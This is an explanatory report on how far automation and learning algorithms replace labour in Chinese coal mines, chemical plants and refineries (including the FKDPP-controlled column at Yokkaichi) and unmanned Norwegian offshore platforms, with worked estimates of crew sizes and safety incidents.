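At the end of 2025, China had 1,066 coal mines that it officially classed as intelligent, with more than 65 per cent of national capacity. The government wants 75 per cent by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China eyes modern coal industry by 2030 for secure, green energy mix* (2026). The label doesn't mean that nobody works at the coal face. The 2021 guidelines set different limits on the number of people working there per shift, depending on how favourable the mine's conditions are:

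| Conditions | Thin and medium seams | Thick seams, cut in one pass | Thick seams, upper coal left to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Routinely unmanned | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Complex | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |

An "unmanned" coal face may still have people on it. *智能化采煤工作面分类、分级评价指标体系*, a proposed classification of automated coal faces, describes the thin-seam type as one where people patrol but do not operate the machines.

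Provinces have their own scoring rules, and crew size can count for very little. Under the Guizhou Energy Bureau's *贵州省智能煤矿评定办法* (2024), even a mine applying for the highest class gets only 2 of the 100 coal-cutting points for keeping its face crew to five, 1 point for six to eight people and none for nine or more. Coal cutting makes up 16 per cent of the total score, so crew size adds at most 0.32 points out of 100, and the pass mark is 80. Most of the other points are for sensors, networks, remote controls and software.

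Having the equipment doesn't guarantee that miners use it. In Xinjiang, intelligent mines account for over 97 per cent of coal output, according to Sxcoal's *Xinjiang invests over 10 bln yuan in smart coal mines*. Yet a draft notice from the region warns companies against building systems just to pass inspections. It says that miners find the equipment hard to operate and that the software is often disconnected from actual production. Mines that leave their systems unused for long periods could lose their rating.

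The national effect on labour also looks modest compared with that at Caojiatan. Sxcoal's *China's coal mining smart transformation still in early stage; further development needed* cites a state television report from November 2025 that covered 1,806 intelligent faces in 907 mines and put the average rise in labour productivity at 20 per cent. That would cut labour per tonne by about 17 per cent. The official 65 per cent therefore measures how widely mines have installed the technology, but is a poor guide to how much work it has taken over.

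### Inspection robots in mines and in simulations

Robots already do some routine inspection underground. At the Xiaobaodang mine in Shaanxi, two people per shift used to watch the main electrical substation and pump room. Robots on wheels and rails now patrol every two hours and raise the alarm if they detect overheating or a faulty switch. A worker quoted in China Daily's *Shanxi speeds up smart coal mines* (2026) used to inspect equipment underground every day and now checks its temperature and condition from a control room.

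Other results come from simulations. *Two-Stage Planning Method Supports Continuous Multi-Robot Mine Inspection* (Nandi, 2026) describes software that divides inspection points among several robots and plans their routes. A robot goes to its next point only if it could still reach a charger afterwards with 20 per cent of its battery left. Otherwise it charges first, at a station the software picks by travel time, expected queue and charging time. The researchers tested this on a two-dimensional map, simulating dust, slopes and rough ground by reducing the robots' speed and increasing their battery use. They didn't test it with robots in a mine, so the study can't show how often mud or a fallen rock would stop one.

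In May 2026, DEEP Robotics used a robot with wheels on its legs in a rescue exercise in a mine tunnel in Zhejiang province. Although the tunnel was real, a planned exercise is easier than months of daily patrols.

### Filling a loader's bucket

Most metal ores are too hard for a shearer, so crews blast the rock. A low vehicle called a load-haul-dump machine then scoops it up and carries it to a truck or shaft. *Continuous control of an underground loader using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that loaders that drove and dumped by themselves were already on sale, but loading still relied on manual control. An operator on the surface can fill the bucket by remote control. If a trip takes five minutes and filling the bucket takes one, one operator could in theory serve five loaders, as long as they reached the rock pile one after another.

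Driving is easier to automate than digging because the loader only has to avoid touching anything, and the tunnel walls don't move, so it can follow a recorded path repeatedly. Digging requires contact, and the force on the bucket depends on how rocks have wedged together below the surface, where no camera can see them. The wheels spin if the loader pushes too hard, and the bucket comes up half empty if it lifts too soon. Each scoop also changes the pile, so repeating the last movement may not work. Even human operators vary a lot in how well they dig.

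The best results by 2021 came from admittance control, which turns a measured force into a movement. A simplified rule might be:

lifting speed = k × (measured force − target force)

Engineers tune the number k. When the rock's resistance exceeds the target, the bucket rises and the resistance falls. When the resistance is below the target, the loader drives further in. The 2021 study instead used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and tested the result on 953 simulated loading cycles. Research on the same problem continued with *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The Kiruna iron mine in Sweden received its third automated loader in 2022.

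### Bolts, explosives, belts and repairs

Every new tunnel needs its roof secured. A bolting crew drills a hole, inserts resin cartridges, pushes in a long steel bolt and tightens it, then fixes mesh to hold back loose rock. Guizhou Energy Bureau's separate standard for automated tunnelling, *贵州省煤矿智能化掘进工作面建设验收有关要求*, requires machines to do all of these steps and limits the crew to five per production shift. But Guizhou's general rules for the highest class of mine require only that bolting rigs monitor their own condition and diagnose faults, so a mine could earn that class with people still installing every bolt.

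The best result that China Energy News reports for a tunnelling machine in a working mine is from Xiaobaodang. Its general manager, Xue Xiaoqiang, said that a Chinese-made shield machine had raised tunnelling speed from less than 100 metres a month to 600. The national guidelines for coal tunnels set 500 metres in average conditions and 1,000 in good conditions. The figure covers tunnelling as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the bolting the machine does.

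There is less evidence for machines that load explosives. Crews usually place the charges in holes drilled into the rock face, often close to freshly blasted ground. *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026) lists blasting and roof support among the priorities for robots, and reports that a joint venture of Lingbao CASBOT has begun working on drilling, loading explosives and installing supports. Zhang gives no trial results for any of these three tasks, so the article shows investment in such machines but not that they can replace the crew.

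Belts, pipes and cables have to move as the work moves. A tunnel's conveyor gets longer as the tunnel advances, while a longwall's belt gets shorter as the face retreats. Guizhou's rules award points for conveyor ends that move themselves and for extending belts by remote control. People still do much of the work of hanging pipes, joining belts and connecting cables.

Repair is the hardest of these jobs to count. Caojiatan plans to use AI to shift from corrective to planned maintenance, but mechanics would still have to change the parts. Limits on crew size can also exclude repair workers. Xinjiang's scoring counts people at the face during production shifts, although mines often do their heaviest maintenance on a separate shift. It also leaves out roving gas inspectors, visiting managers and staff on inspection rounds.

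## A chemical plant's distillation column run by a learning algorithm

Materials in oil refineries and chemical plants move through pipes, and automatic controllers set most of the valves. Operators still adjust the valves that the controllers handle badly. Since 2022, a learning algorithm has adjusted two of these valves in place of operators at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of the synthetic rubber in tyres and hoses.

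The two valves belong to a distillation column, a tall steel cylinder that separates liquids by boiling point. Heat boils the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays while cooler liquid runs down over them. Components that boil easily collect at the top, and the rest at the bottom. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the column needs careful control. If the liquid at the bottom gets too low, the pumps can run dry, and if too high, it can flood the trays.

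### From a single valve to the whole plant

The simplest form of control is a feedback loop, which uses one measurement to move one valve. Most loops follow a rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

valve opening = b + Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error, the gap between the measurement and its target, and b is the valve's normal opening. Kp sets how far the valve moves for an error of a given size. The integral, ∫e dt, adds up the error over time, and Ki sets how strongly the valve responds to that total. The derivative, de/dt, is how fast the error is changing, and Kd sets how strongly the valve responds to that rate. Engineers choose the three K values for each loop.

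The integral term matters when conditions change permanently. Without it, a tank controller might open its valve from 40 to 50 per cent when the level rises by 5 points. If the extra liquid keeps flowing in, the valve has to stay at 50, and only the 5-point error keeps it there, so the level stays too high. The integral term keeps growing while any error remains, so it continues to open the valve until the level is back on target.

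A distributed control system, or DCS, runs all the loops in a plant on a network of small computers. It also raises alarms and gives operators screens where they can change a target or take over a valve.

Model predictive control coordinates several loops at once. Engineers first nudge each valve and record how the temperatures, pressures and levels respond, then build a model from the results. Every minute or so, the software looks for the series of moves that minimises a sum such as:

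Σ (predicted value − target)² + λ × Σ (size of move)²

The software also has to keep everything within set limits. The number λ discourages large, jerky moves. The software makes only the first move in the series, then reads the instruments again and recalculates. Companies often call this advanced process control, or APC. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) report in *Smart control, real impact* that a typical project takes seven to eight months, but they work for Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems that sells the learning algorithm as an alternative.

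Operators choose the targets and step in when the software can't control the process. PID has trouble with large disturbances and with long delays between moving a valve and seeing the effect, according to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that even in plants with both PID and APC, experienced operators sometimes switch off automatic control, for example when rain suddenly cools the equipment.

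### Two valves, every 15 minutes

Yokkaichi's operators tried to keep the butadiene column's level steady and its product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the steam it needed. Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance. The staff had tried and failed to automate the two main valves with the DCS and APC, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day.

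In August 2020 the plant, then owned by JSR, began a trial of Yokogawa's algorithm, FKDPP. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the algorithm on it. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they trained it again. For the next six months the algorithm only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the DCS.

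On 17 January 2022 the algorithm took direct control of both valves. It ran the column for 35 days without anyone taking over, and all the product met its specification. Fixed rules limited its moves, and operators could return to ordinary DCS control at any time. The managers told Yokogawa that they had "no worries at all", but several operators phoned one manager during the test to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

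The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the algorithm in March 2023. By 2026, the algorithm had run the valves for more than four years without problems caused by the model, a company manager said in a talk reported by Control Global.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the trained model copes with changes to the plant. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the same model had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, right after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but engineers have clearly kept improving the model. The current version keeps the level within 5 per cent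 of its target, and the staff want to narrow that to 2 per cent.

The best-known result is a 40 per cent cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. Donepudi and colleagues describe this as a cut in the column's steam consumption, but a footnote in the 2023 announcement limits it to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If maintaining the level took half of the column's steam, for example, total use would have fallen by 20 per cent. The comparison also can't show that the algorithm would beat a well-designed predictive controller, since the plant never got one to work on these valves.

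The algorithm saves less labour than one might expect from the energy saving. If each adjustment took an operator a minute, it saves about 1.6 hours of work a day, or 0.3 person-years a year. That doesn't eliminate a job, but the algorithm also spares operators the interruptions, which may matter more to them than the time saved.

### How FKDPP learns

FKDPP stands for factorial kernel dynamic policy programming. Zhu, Cui and colleagues introduced it in a 2018 paper from Yokogawa's collaboration with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and tried it on a model of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, like the software for filling a loader's bucket. Each action earns a score called a reward, and the algorithm comes to prefer actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free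 Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, gives the update rule behind it:

Ψₖ₊₁(s, a) = Ψₖ(s, a) + R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) × MηΨₖ(s′) − MηΨₖ(s)

- s is the state of the plant, a is an action such as opening a valve slightly, and s′ is a state that may follow.
- Ψₖ(s, a) is the preference for action a in state s after k rounds of learning.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward.
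- P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and Σ adds up all the possible next states.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.
- MηΨₖ(s) is an average of the preferences for all the actions available in state s. Each action has a weight of exp(η × its preference), so actions with higher preferences count for more, and η sets how much more.

Suppose opening a valve has a preference of 2 in a state where the average is 3. The move earns a reward of 1 and always leads to a state where the average is 4. If γ is 0.95, the new preference is 2 + 1 + 0.95 × 4 − 3 = 3.8. The preference goes up because the move turned out better than the average for that state. In practice the probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm uses the next state that occurs.

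Cui derives the rule by adding a penalty for changing the policy too much in one round. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010), an earlier paper on the method, shows that repeating the rule gradually moves the policy towards the best one. Small steps keep learning stable when there are few trials.

A column's readings vary continuously, so no table could list a preference for every combination. The "kernel" part of the algorithm handles this by storing a limited set of examples and estimating the preference in a new situation from the examples most like it.

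"Factorial" refers to splitting up the actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves give 25 combinations and 13 valves give 1.2 billion. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) develops the approach further and breaks these combinations into smaller parts that a computer can handle.

An experiment with real water tanks shows how the learning works on a small scale. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used an earlier version of the algorithm without the factorial part. A pump lifted water to the top of three tanks, and the algorithm had to keep the bottom one 30 per cent full by adjusting the flow into the top one. Every two seconds it could move the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was:

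R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The algorithm received 3 points when the level was exactly right and none when the tank was empty. It learned from 30 trials of 200 moves each, which took about four hours. When it received one set of readings per move, it never settled reliably within 5 points of the target. With four sets per move, which showed how the levels were changing, it settled in 82 seconds. A PID controller overshot and took 208 seconds.

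However, the PID controller was more accurate once it settled, holding an average level of 29.96 per cent while the algorithm averaged 31.36. The researchers had tuned the PID controller by a 1942 method that often causes overshoot, so a better-tuned one might have closed much of the gap in speed.

### Larger units and newer systems

Yokogawa has since installed several FKDPP agents that work together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a unit that removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, by dissolving them in a liquid called amine. Steam then heats the amine, which drives out the gases and lets the plant reuse the liquid. Yokogawa (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, and that operators intervened much less. These were early results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

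A different AI system runs part of a refinery in Kawasaki. ENEOS Corporation, which bought the Yokkaichi business in April 2022, developed it with Preferred Networks, an AI company. Preferred Networks (2023) reports in *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* that the AI has run a butadiene unit since January 2023. Since January 2024 it has also run a crude distillation unit, which does the first separation of the refinery's oil. The crude unit has 930 sensors. The AI monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, even when the refinery switches crude oils, according to ENEOS (2024).

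Kawasaki is better evidence than Yokkaichi that AI can manage a large unit, because a change of crude disturbs the whole column and operators need years of experience to handle it. ENEOS says the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation but doesn't say by how much.

AI control is also getting easier to install. Donepudi and colleagues describe a separate AI computer that connects to the plant's DCS. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its own DCS with AI control as a standard function (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the algorithm now runs in the same controllers as the ordinary loops, and operators monitor it the same way. Engineers still have to train it for each process.

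Language models have been used in control rooms mainly as advisers. TotalEnergies has tried Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a coker, a unit that turns the heaviest part of the oil into lighter products and solid coke. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* describes the assistant's purpose as warning operators of likely maintenance problems before they happen. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Winning the AI race in refining* describes agents that can make some changes themselves within set limits. An adviser could help a less experienced operator do a veteran's work, but the plant would still need an operator.

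### Two valves out of a thousand or more

The Port Arthur refinery has 47 process units and typically handles 238,000 barrels a day, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). The Kawasaki AI adjusts 13 valves on one unit, and a widely used simulation of a whole vinyl acetate process has 26 adjustable variables, according to Dave's *Vinyl Acetate Process Model*. At 13 to 26 per unit, a refinery with 47 units would have roughly 600 to 1,200 valves and other devices under automatic control, each usually with its own control loop. The true number is probably higher because these counts leave out many minor loops. Operators turn thousands more valves by hand.

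PID already controls most of a refinery's automatic valves well enough, so not all of them would need AI. ENEOS Materials chose to keep the PID and APC loops that already worked and looked for a process where operators still had to step in often. The number of such processes in a refinery is a better guide than the total number of valves to how much routine work AI could take over. There seems to be no public count of these processes.

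### Start-up, faults and the Texas City explosion

The results from Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Kawasaki come from units that were already running. Start-up is harder to automate because conditions change throughout the unit at once, instruments may be outside their range, and operators have to open and close manual valves in the right order. Plants automate parts of the sequence, but people usually decide when to move to the next step.

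On 23 March 2005, an explosion occurred at BP's Texas City refinery while operators were restarting a distillation column about 52 metres tall. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, the column's level instrument covered only the bottom few metres, and the night shift had filled the column past that range. Operators often did this on purpose because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heated the column.

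The day shift then fed more liquid in for about three hours with the outlet closed. At about 20,000 barrels a day, some 2,500 barrels went in while almost nothing came out. The instrument wrongly showed the level falling slowly, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. One person in the control room was running three units, and the display didn't show inflow and outflow side by side.

When the pressure rose, the crew vented some gas and turned down the furnace, both sensible responses to high pressure. They also opened the outlet, but the hot liquid leaving the column passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The column's contents boiled up and overflowed, and the escaping vapour caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

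Software could have compared the flows into and out of the column better than the operators, who the Board found were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. But an algorithm that relied on the same false level reading might have done no better. Staff had reported faults in the level instrument before the start-up, and replacing the operators with AI would not have fixed them.

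### Why safety shutdown systems stay separate

A safety shutdown system monitors a few dangerous conditions, such as a very high liquid level, and responds with a fixed action, such as closing the feed valve. It has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a fault in the control system is unlikely to disable it too. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the refinery's distillation columns have several level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling.

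Suppose a control system lets a column overfill once every 10 years, and the shutdown system fails to respond to one dangerous event in 100. If the two systems fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If they share a level sensor, and faults in that sensor cause half of the overfills, the shutdown system will miss all of those, and an accident will happen about once every 20 years.

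*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints, or limits the controller must never cross, a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. Penalising a high level during training doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will avoid one in a situation it has never met. Engineers can test a fixed shutdown rule by feeding it a high reading and checking that the valve closes. At Yokkaichi, the existing alarms and shutdown systems stayed on. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier", according to Control Global.

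A shutdown usually prevents the worst outcome, but operators then have to find out what went wrong, make the equipment safe for any repair and restart the plant.

### Control-room and field operators

In a refinery, control-room operators watch the screens, change targets and respond to alarms. Field operators work outside, where they turn manual valves, take samples, start pumps, isolate equipment for repair and make inspection rounds. AI that adjusts valves through the distributed control system (DCS) does some of the control-room operators' work but almost none of the field operators' work.

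Filling one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.4 people working 2,000 hours each. A refinery with eight control-room posts and 20 field posts would therefore need about 123 operators. If AI allowed it to cut half the control-room posts, it would need 18 fewer operators, a reduction of 14 per cent. At a refinery the size of Port Arthur, each control-room post accounts for only about a third of a second of labour per barrel.

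Even that cut might be hard to make, because refineries need enough people for their worst hour. An operator who has nothing to do for most of a shift may be essential when several units go wrong at once. If the plant instead gave that operator more units to look after, they could face more faults than they could handle.

Automation can also weaken the skills people need in an emergency, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. If the AI at Yokkaichi is stopped, the plant returns to normal DCS operation and operators have to adjust the two valves themselves again. After more than four years of AI control, some may have had little practice. Simulators could help. The staff also told Yokogawa they had picked up new ideas from watching the AI.

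## Offshore platforms with no permanent crew

When AI adjusts a refinery's valves, field operators still have most of their work to do. Oil companies have a stronger reason to do without such workers at sea, where each one needs a bed, a helicopter seat and a place in a lifeboat. *Bruk av SOV/W2W på norsk sokkel* (Etterlid, 2024), a presentation by an engineer at Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reports about 25,000 offshore workers and 102 fixed and mobile installations in Norway. That averages about 245 workers per installation, presumably including people at home between stints. Some of the newest platforms have no permanent crew, though people still visit to maintain them.

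### Oseberg H and its visitors

Equinor started production at Oseberg H in October 2018. The platform stands in about 110 metres of water. Operators control it remotely from the Oseberg field centre, eight kilometres away. It has no living quarters, helideck or lifeboat, and "not even a toilet", according to Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018). The company planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year.

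Maslin's *Less is more* lists five normally unmanned platforms on the Norwegian continental shelf that predate Oseberg H, which Equinor called the first unmanned platform there. Oseberg H was the first in Norway to rely on a ship with a gangway. The ship, Island Clipper, holds its position beside the platform and lowers a gangway up to 30 metres long, which compensates for the ship's movement in the waves. The gangway stays connected while anyone is on the platform because it is the main escape route.

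At first, a drilling rig was attached to the platform, where maintenance workers lived on the rig. The rig was due to stay until spring 2020, according to Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med Equinors forberedelse til bruk av fartøy med gangbro* (2019). Regular visits by ship could begin only after it left.

The best public count of those visits comes from the ship's owner, Island Offshore. Bø (2024), in *Experience with W2W from Vessel to Oil&Gas Installations*, reports 630 gangway landings and 7,970 transfers of people at Oseberg H between November 2019 and September 2024, or about 130 landings and 1,650 transfers a year. One campaign can include many landings, and some of the early ones were tests, so the count can't show whether Equinor kept to one or two campaigns a year. It does allow a rough estimate of the labour. Suppose a transfer is one person crossing once, and each worker crosses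 four times a day (out, back for lunch, out again and back) and spends ten hours on the platform:

1,650 ÷ 4 × 10 ≈ 4,100 person-hours a year

That is about two person-years. With six crossings a day it would be 2,750 hours, and with two it would be 8,250.

Much of the work is ordinary. During one visit that Havtil audited in 2024, the crew did general checks, worked on the crane's control unit and some valve actuators (which open and close valves), and cleaned with a pressure washer. Etterlid notes that Equinor uses the ship for unplanned work as well as planned campaigns.

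The visits also carry risks. On 30 May 2025, a hydraulic hose on the gangway burst while 18 people were on Oseberg H. The gangway caught on the platform's railings and scraped them as the ship moved, throwing off sparks that could have ignited any leaking gas. Managers at the field centre shut down production for 21 hours, and a rescue helicopter winched everyone off. On 28 October another hose failed, and a helicopter had to collect three people who had gone aboard for a preliminary check. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Havtil found that Equinor had never assessed the risk of losing control of the gangway while it was connected, and had held no drills for it.

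### Five types of unmanned platform

Oseberg H is a wellhead platform, which holds the valves at the top of the wells and sends untreated oil and gas to a larger "host" platform. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen 2016), a report by the engineering firm Ramboll for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, sorts such platforms into five types. The table also converts the report's maintenance hours into person-years.

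| Type | Equipment and access | Typical visits | Person-hours a year | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helideck, large crane, fire-water system, some process equipment | Weekly to almost daily | No figure | No figure |
| 1 | Helideck, emergency shelter, crane; simpler firefighting equipment | Every 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 | 2.5–3 |
| 2 | Small crane; access by boat, no process equipment | Every 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 | 0.75–1.5 |
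| 3 | No crane or shelter; access by gangway from a ship | Every 6–24 months | Under 500 | Under 0.25 |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck; access by boat | Twice a week to every two weeks | No figure | No figure |

The hours are for mature platforms with about ten wells. They come from Ramboll's experience and interviews with owners, and they leave out well service, such as lowering tools into a well. Nielsen calls the type 3 figure theoretical, and there is some reason to doubt it. Three Danish type 2 platforms in the 1990s needed only 567 to 713 hours a year, but they were fairly new and had one to three wells each. To match the type 3 figure, a platform with ten wells would have to need fewer hours than these did, even as it aged.

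Oseberg H is closest to type 3, although it has a simple crane. Even the low estimate from the gangway count, 2,750 hours, is more than five times the theoretical limit. Well service and test crossings may account for some of the gap, but the count does not support the idea that a platform like this needs only a quarter of a person-year.

The simplest platforms, type 4, get more visits than types 1 to 3. They usually stand in shallow water near the shore, where a boat can reach them easily, so designers have had less reason to avoid visits.

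Older platforms can need far more labour. Sleipner B, one of the five that Maslin lists, has seven beds. According to Offshore Norge's *Behovet for bruk av SOV(W2W)-konseptet også for bemannede innretninger* (2024), seven people go there for four days every fortnight. At 12 hours a day, that comes to about 8,700 hours a year, or 4.4 person-years. Other workers fly in for the day, on about 260 return flights a year.

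### Designing the maintenance out

Nielsen's method is to remove the need for maintenance at the design stage. The number of parts matters as much as their quality. If failures occur at random, the chance of getting from one visit to the next without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−n × t ÷ MTBF)

Here n is the number of parts whose failure would stop production, t is the time between visits, and MTBF is the mean time between failures of each part. Suppose a platform has 20 such parts, each failing once a century on average, and a crew visits every six months. The chance of no failure between visits is 90 per cent. With 200 parts it drops to 37 per cent.

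Designers therefore leave out as much as they can, starting with equipment that only serves visitors. A helideck requires a shelter in case bad weather strands the crew, and Norwegian rules at the time of the report also required fire-water pumps, which someone then has to visit to test. Fire extinguishers and inflatable life rafts also need regular inspection, so the crew can bring them along instead. Designers also omit spare equipment, because each spare is another machine to maintain. Nielsen recommends a single, highly reliable unit.

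Better materials eliminate some of the remaining work. Corrosion-resistant alloys need fewer inspections, and with special coatings they can nearly eliminate repainting over a platform's life. This avoids much of the work that contractors did on the Statfjord platforms. Oseberg H uses these alloys extensively, according to Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan*. Its designers also made the pipe walls thick enough to hold for at least five minutes in a fire fed by a small leak, so that people could escape, according to Havtil's *Rapport etter tverrfaglig tilsyn med utforming og forberedelse til bruk* (2016). Thick steel needs much less testing than a system of emergency valves.

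When something does fail, the crew replaces a whole module. If a valve actuator sticks, they swap it for another instead of repairing it on the platform. This makes the visit shorter and easier to plan. It might also suit a robot, because removing a known unit is more predictable than finding a worn part inside it. But somebody still has to repair the old actuator ashore or build a new one.

The host can supply power and chemicals through an umbilical, a bundle of cables and tubes on the seabed. The power cable avoids the need for a diesel generator, which would require refuelling trips and often causes stoppages. Nielsen estimates that an umbilical usually pays off up to 10 kilometres from the host if the field will produce for at least three to five years, and up to 15 kilometres if it will produce for seven or eight.

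Types 2 and 3 typically run for 95 to 99.5 per cent of the time, so the low hours don't lead to frequent stoppages. But designers can overlook rare failures with serious consequences. In its 2016 audit of Oseberg H, Havtil criticised Equinor (then Statoil) for assessing how likely each failure was before considering how severe it would be. The company couldn't show how its maintenance programme would cover severe but unlikely failures.

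### What separators and compressors add

A simple wellhead platform has few moving parts. Pressure in the reservoir pushes oil and gas up the well, through several valves and into a pipeline. The valves move only occasionally, and the host processes the oil and gas.

Processing starts in a separator, a large steel vessel in which gas rises and oil floats on water. The vessel may have no moving parts, but it needs instruments to measure the two liquid levels, valves to drain each liquid at the right rate, and relief valves to protect it from high pressure. Sand from the wells collects at the bottom and wears away the drain valves. Eventually a crew has to isolate the separator, open it and check the inside for corrosion.

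A compressor is more demanding. It raises the pressure of the gas enough to send it through a pipeline or back into the reservoir, and its shaft may turn thousands of times a minute. Bearings hold the shaft in place, seals keep the gas in, and coolers remove the heat of compression. Many compressors also need a lubrication system with its own pumps and filters. Liquid droplets in the gas can damage the blades, so another vessel has to remove them first. Sensors shut the machine down if it vibrates too much or overheats, so a false reading can also stop production.

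Nielsen gives no maintenance hours for rotating equipment, but lists booster compressors and transfer pumps among the reasons a field may need a type 0 or type 1 platform. On type 0 platforms, which have some process equipment, about 60 per cent of maintenance is unscheduled, whereas managers on Statfjord aimed for 20 per cent. Unscheduled work is hard to do on a platform that people visit twice a year, mostly in summer.

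Rotating equipment doesn't always need a permanent crew. Since 2015, Equinor has run gas compressors on the seabed at its Åsgard field, where no mechanic can visit them. They are housed in modules that a ship can lift out and replace. Such machines are expensive, and keeping them running requires spare modules and a suitable ship.

### Munin and Hugin A

Aker BP is about to test how much processing above water can be done without a permanent crew. Its Yggdrasil development in the North Sea includes Munin, an unmanned processing platform, and Hugin A, a larger processing platform that the company plans to leave unmanned only for periods. A third platform, Hugin B, is a normally unmanned wellhead platform, which is easier to run without a crew than a processing platform.

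Munin has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck, and people are supposed to visit only for planned campaigns. Kristian Bay Næss, who is responsible for Yggdrasil's operations at Aker BP, says in Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026) that staff in a Stavanger control room will be able to start, run and safely shut down the whole process plant without anyone touching it offshore. Aker BP chose materials and equipment that need little maintenance, and plans to use AI from the first day to help schedule that maintenance. Munin will send its output to Hugin A, which has 42 cabins, so Munin probably won't have to do all the processing itself.

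As of December 2026, Yggdrasil had not produced any oil, and Aker BP planned to start production in 2027. The topside of Hugin B left its construction yard in July, according to Offshore Engineer's *Hugin B Platform Topside En Route to North Sea Development* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Costs Rise for Aker BP's Yggdrasil and Valhall-Fenris Oil and Gas Projects* (2026) reports that the cost of the whole development had risen by 9.8 per cent by October. Havtil has consented to a floating hotel at Munin, presumably for the workers finishing the platform. Such hotels typically hold about 400 people.

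Aker BP has already had trouble getting workers to Munin. It planned to take them on a 12-hour voyage aboard its service ship, Olympic Notos, but withdrew a 7 December departure from the timetable, according to *Aker BPs båtavgang til Munin tatt av rutetabellen* (Teige, 2026). One union had raised concerns about rest time and safety. In Aker BP's 2023 trial of a gangway ship at its Valhall field, the ship made six landings but transferred nobody because the gangway's new control system never received approval.

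Munin will provide much better evidence than Oseberg H about whether machines can run a process plant alone. The useful figures will be how often it stops, how many unplanned visits it needs and how many hours people spend on board. Collecting them will take several years of operation, since new equipment can have early faults and corrosion takes time to appear.

### How much of the saving comes from automation

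When Oseberg H started up, Anders Opedal, then an Equinor executive, called it "digitalisation in practice" and an example of "simplification in practice". Simplification explains more of the saving. Denmark has had unmanned platforms since the early 1980s, when control systems were crude by today's standards. Type 1 and type 2 platforms both run by remote control, but type 2 needs half the labour or less, mainly because it has less equipment. Nielsen advises designers to use as few instruments as possible, since instruments need maintenance too.

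Oseberg H also had no crew to remove. Equinor's alternative was to put the wells on the seabed, where nobody could have lived either.

Automation is still essential, because without remote control somebody would have to stay on board to work the valves. It can also reduce trips to the platform. On many older platforms, someone may have to travel out to reset a shutdown that started on the platform, even after a false alarm. People still fly to Sleipner B by helicopter to deal with faults and resets. On type 3 platforms, operators can check the equipment by camera and restart it from the host.

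Some of the work of running a platform with no permanent crew is done elsewhere. The crew of the Oseberg field centre look after the separators that handle Oseberg H's oil. This saves equipment and labour if the field centre has spare capacity, because the same separators and crew can serve more wells. Planning is done ashore, and a visiting ship serves as living quarters, office, store and workshop. On platforms such as Munin, the ship also supplies water, compressed air, diesel and nitrogen, according to Aker BP's *W2W*.

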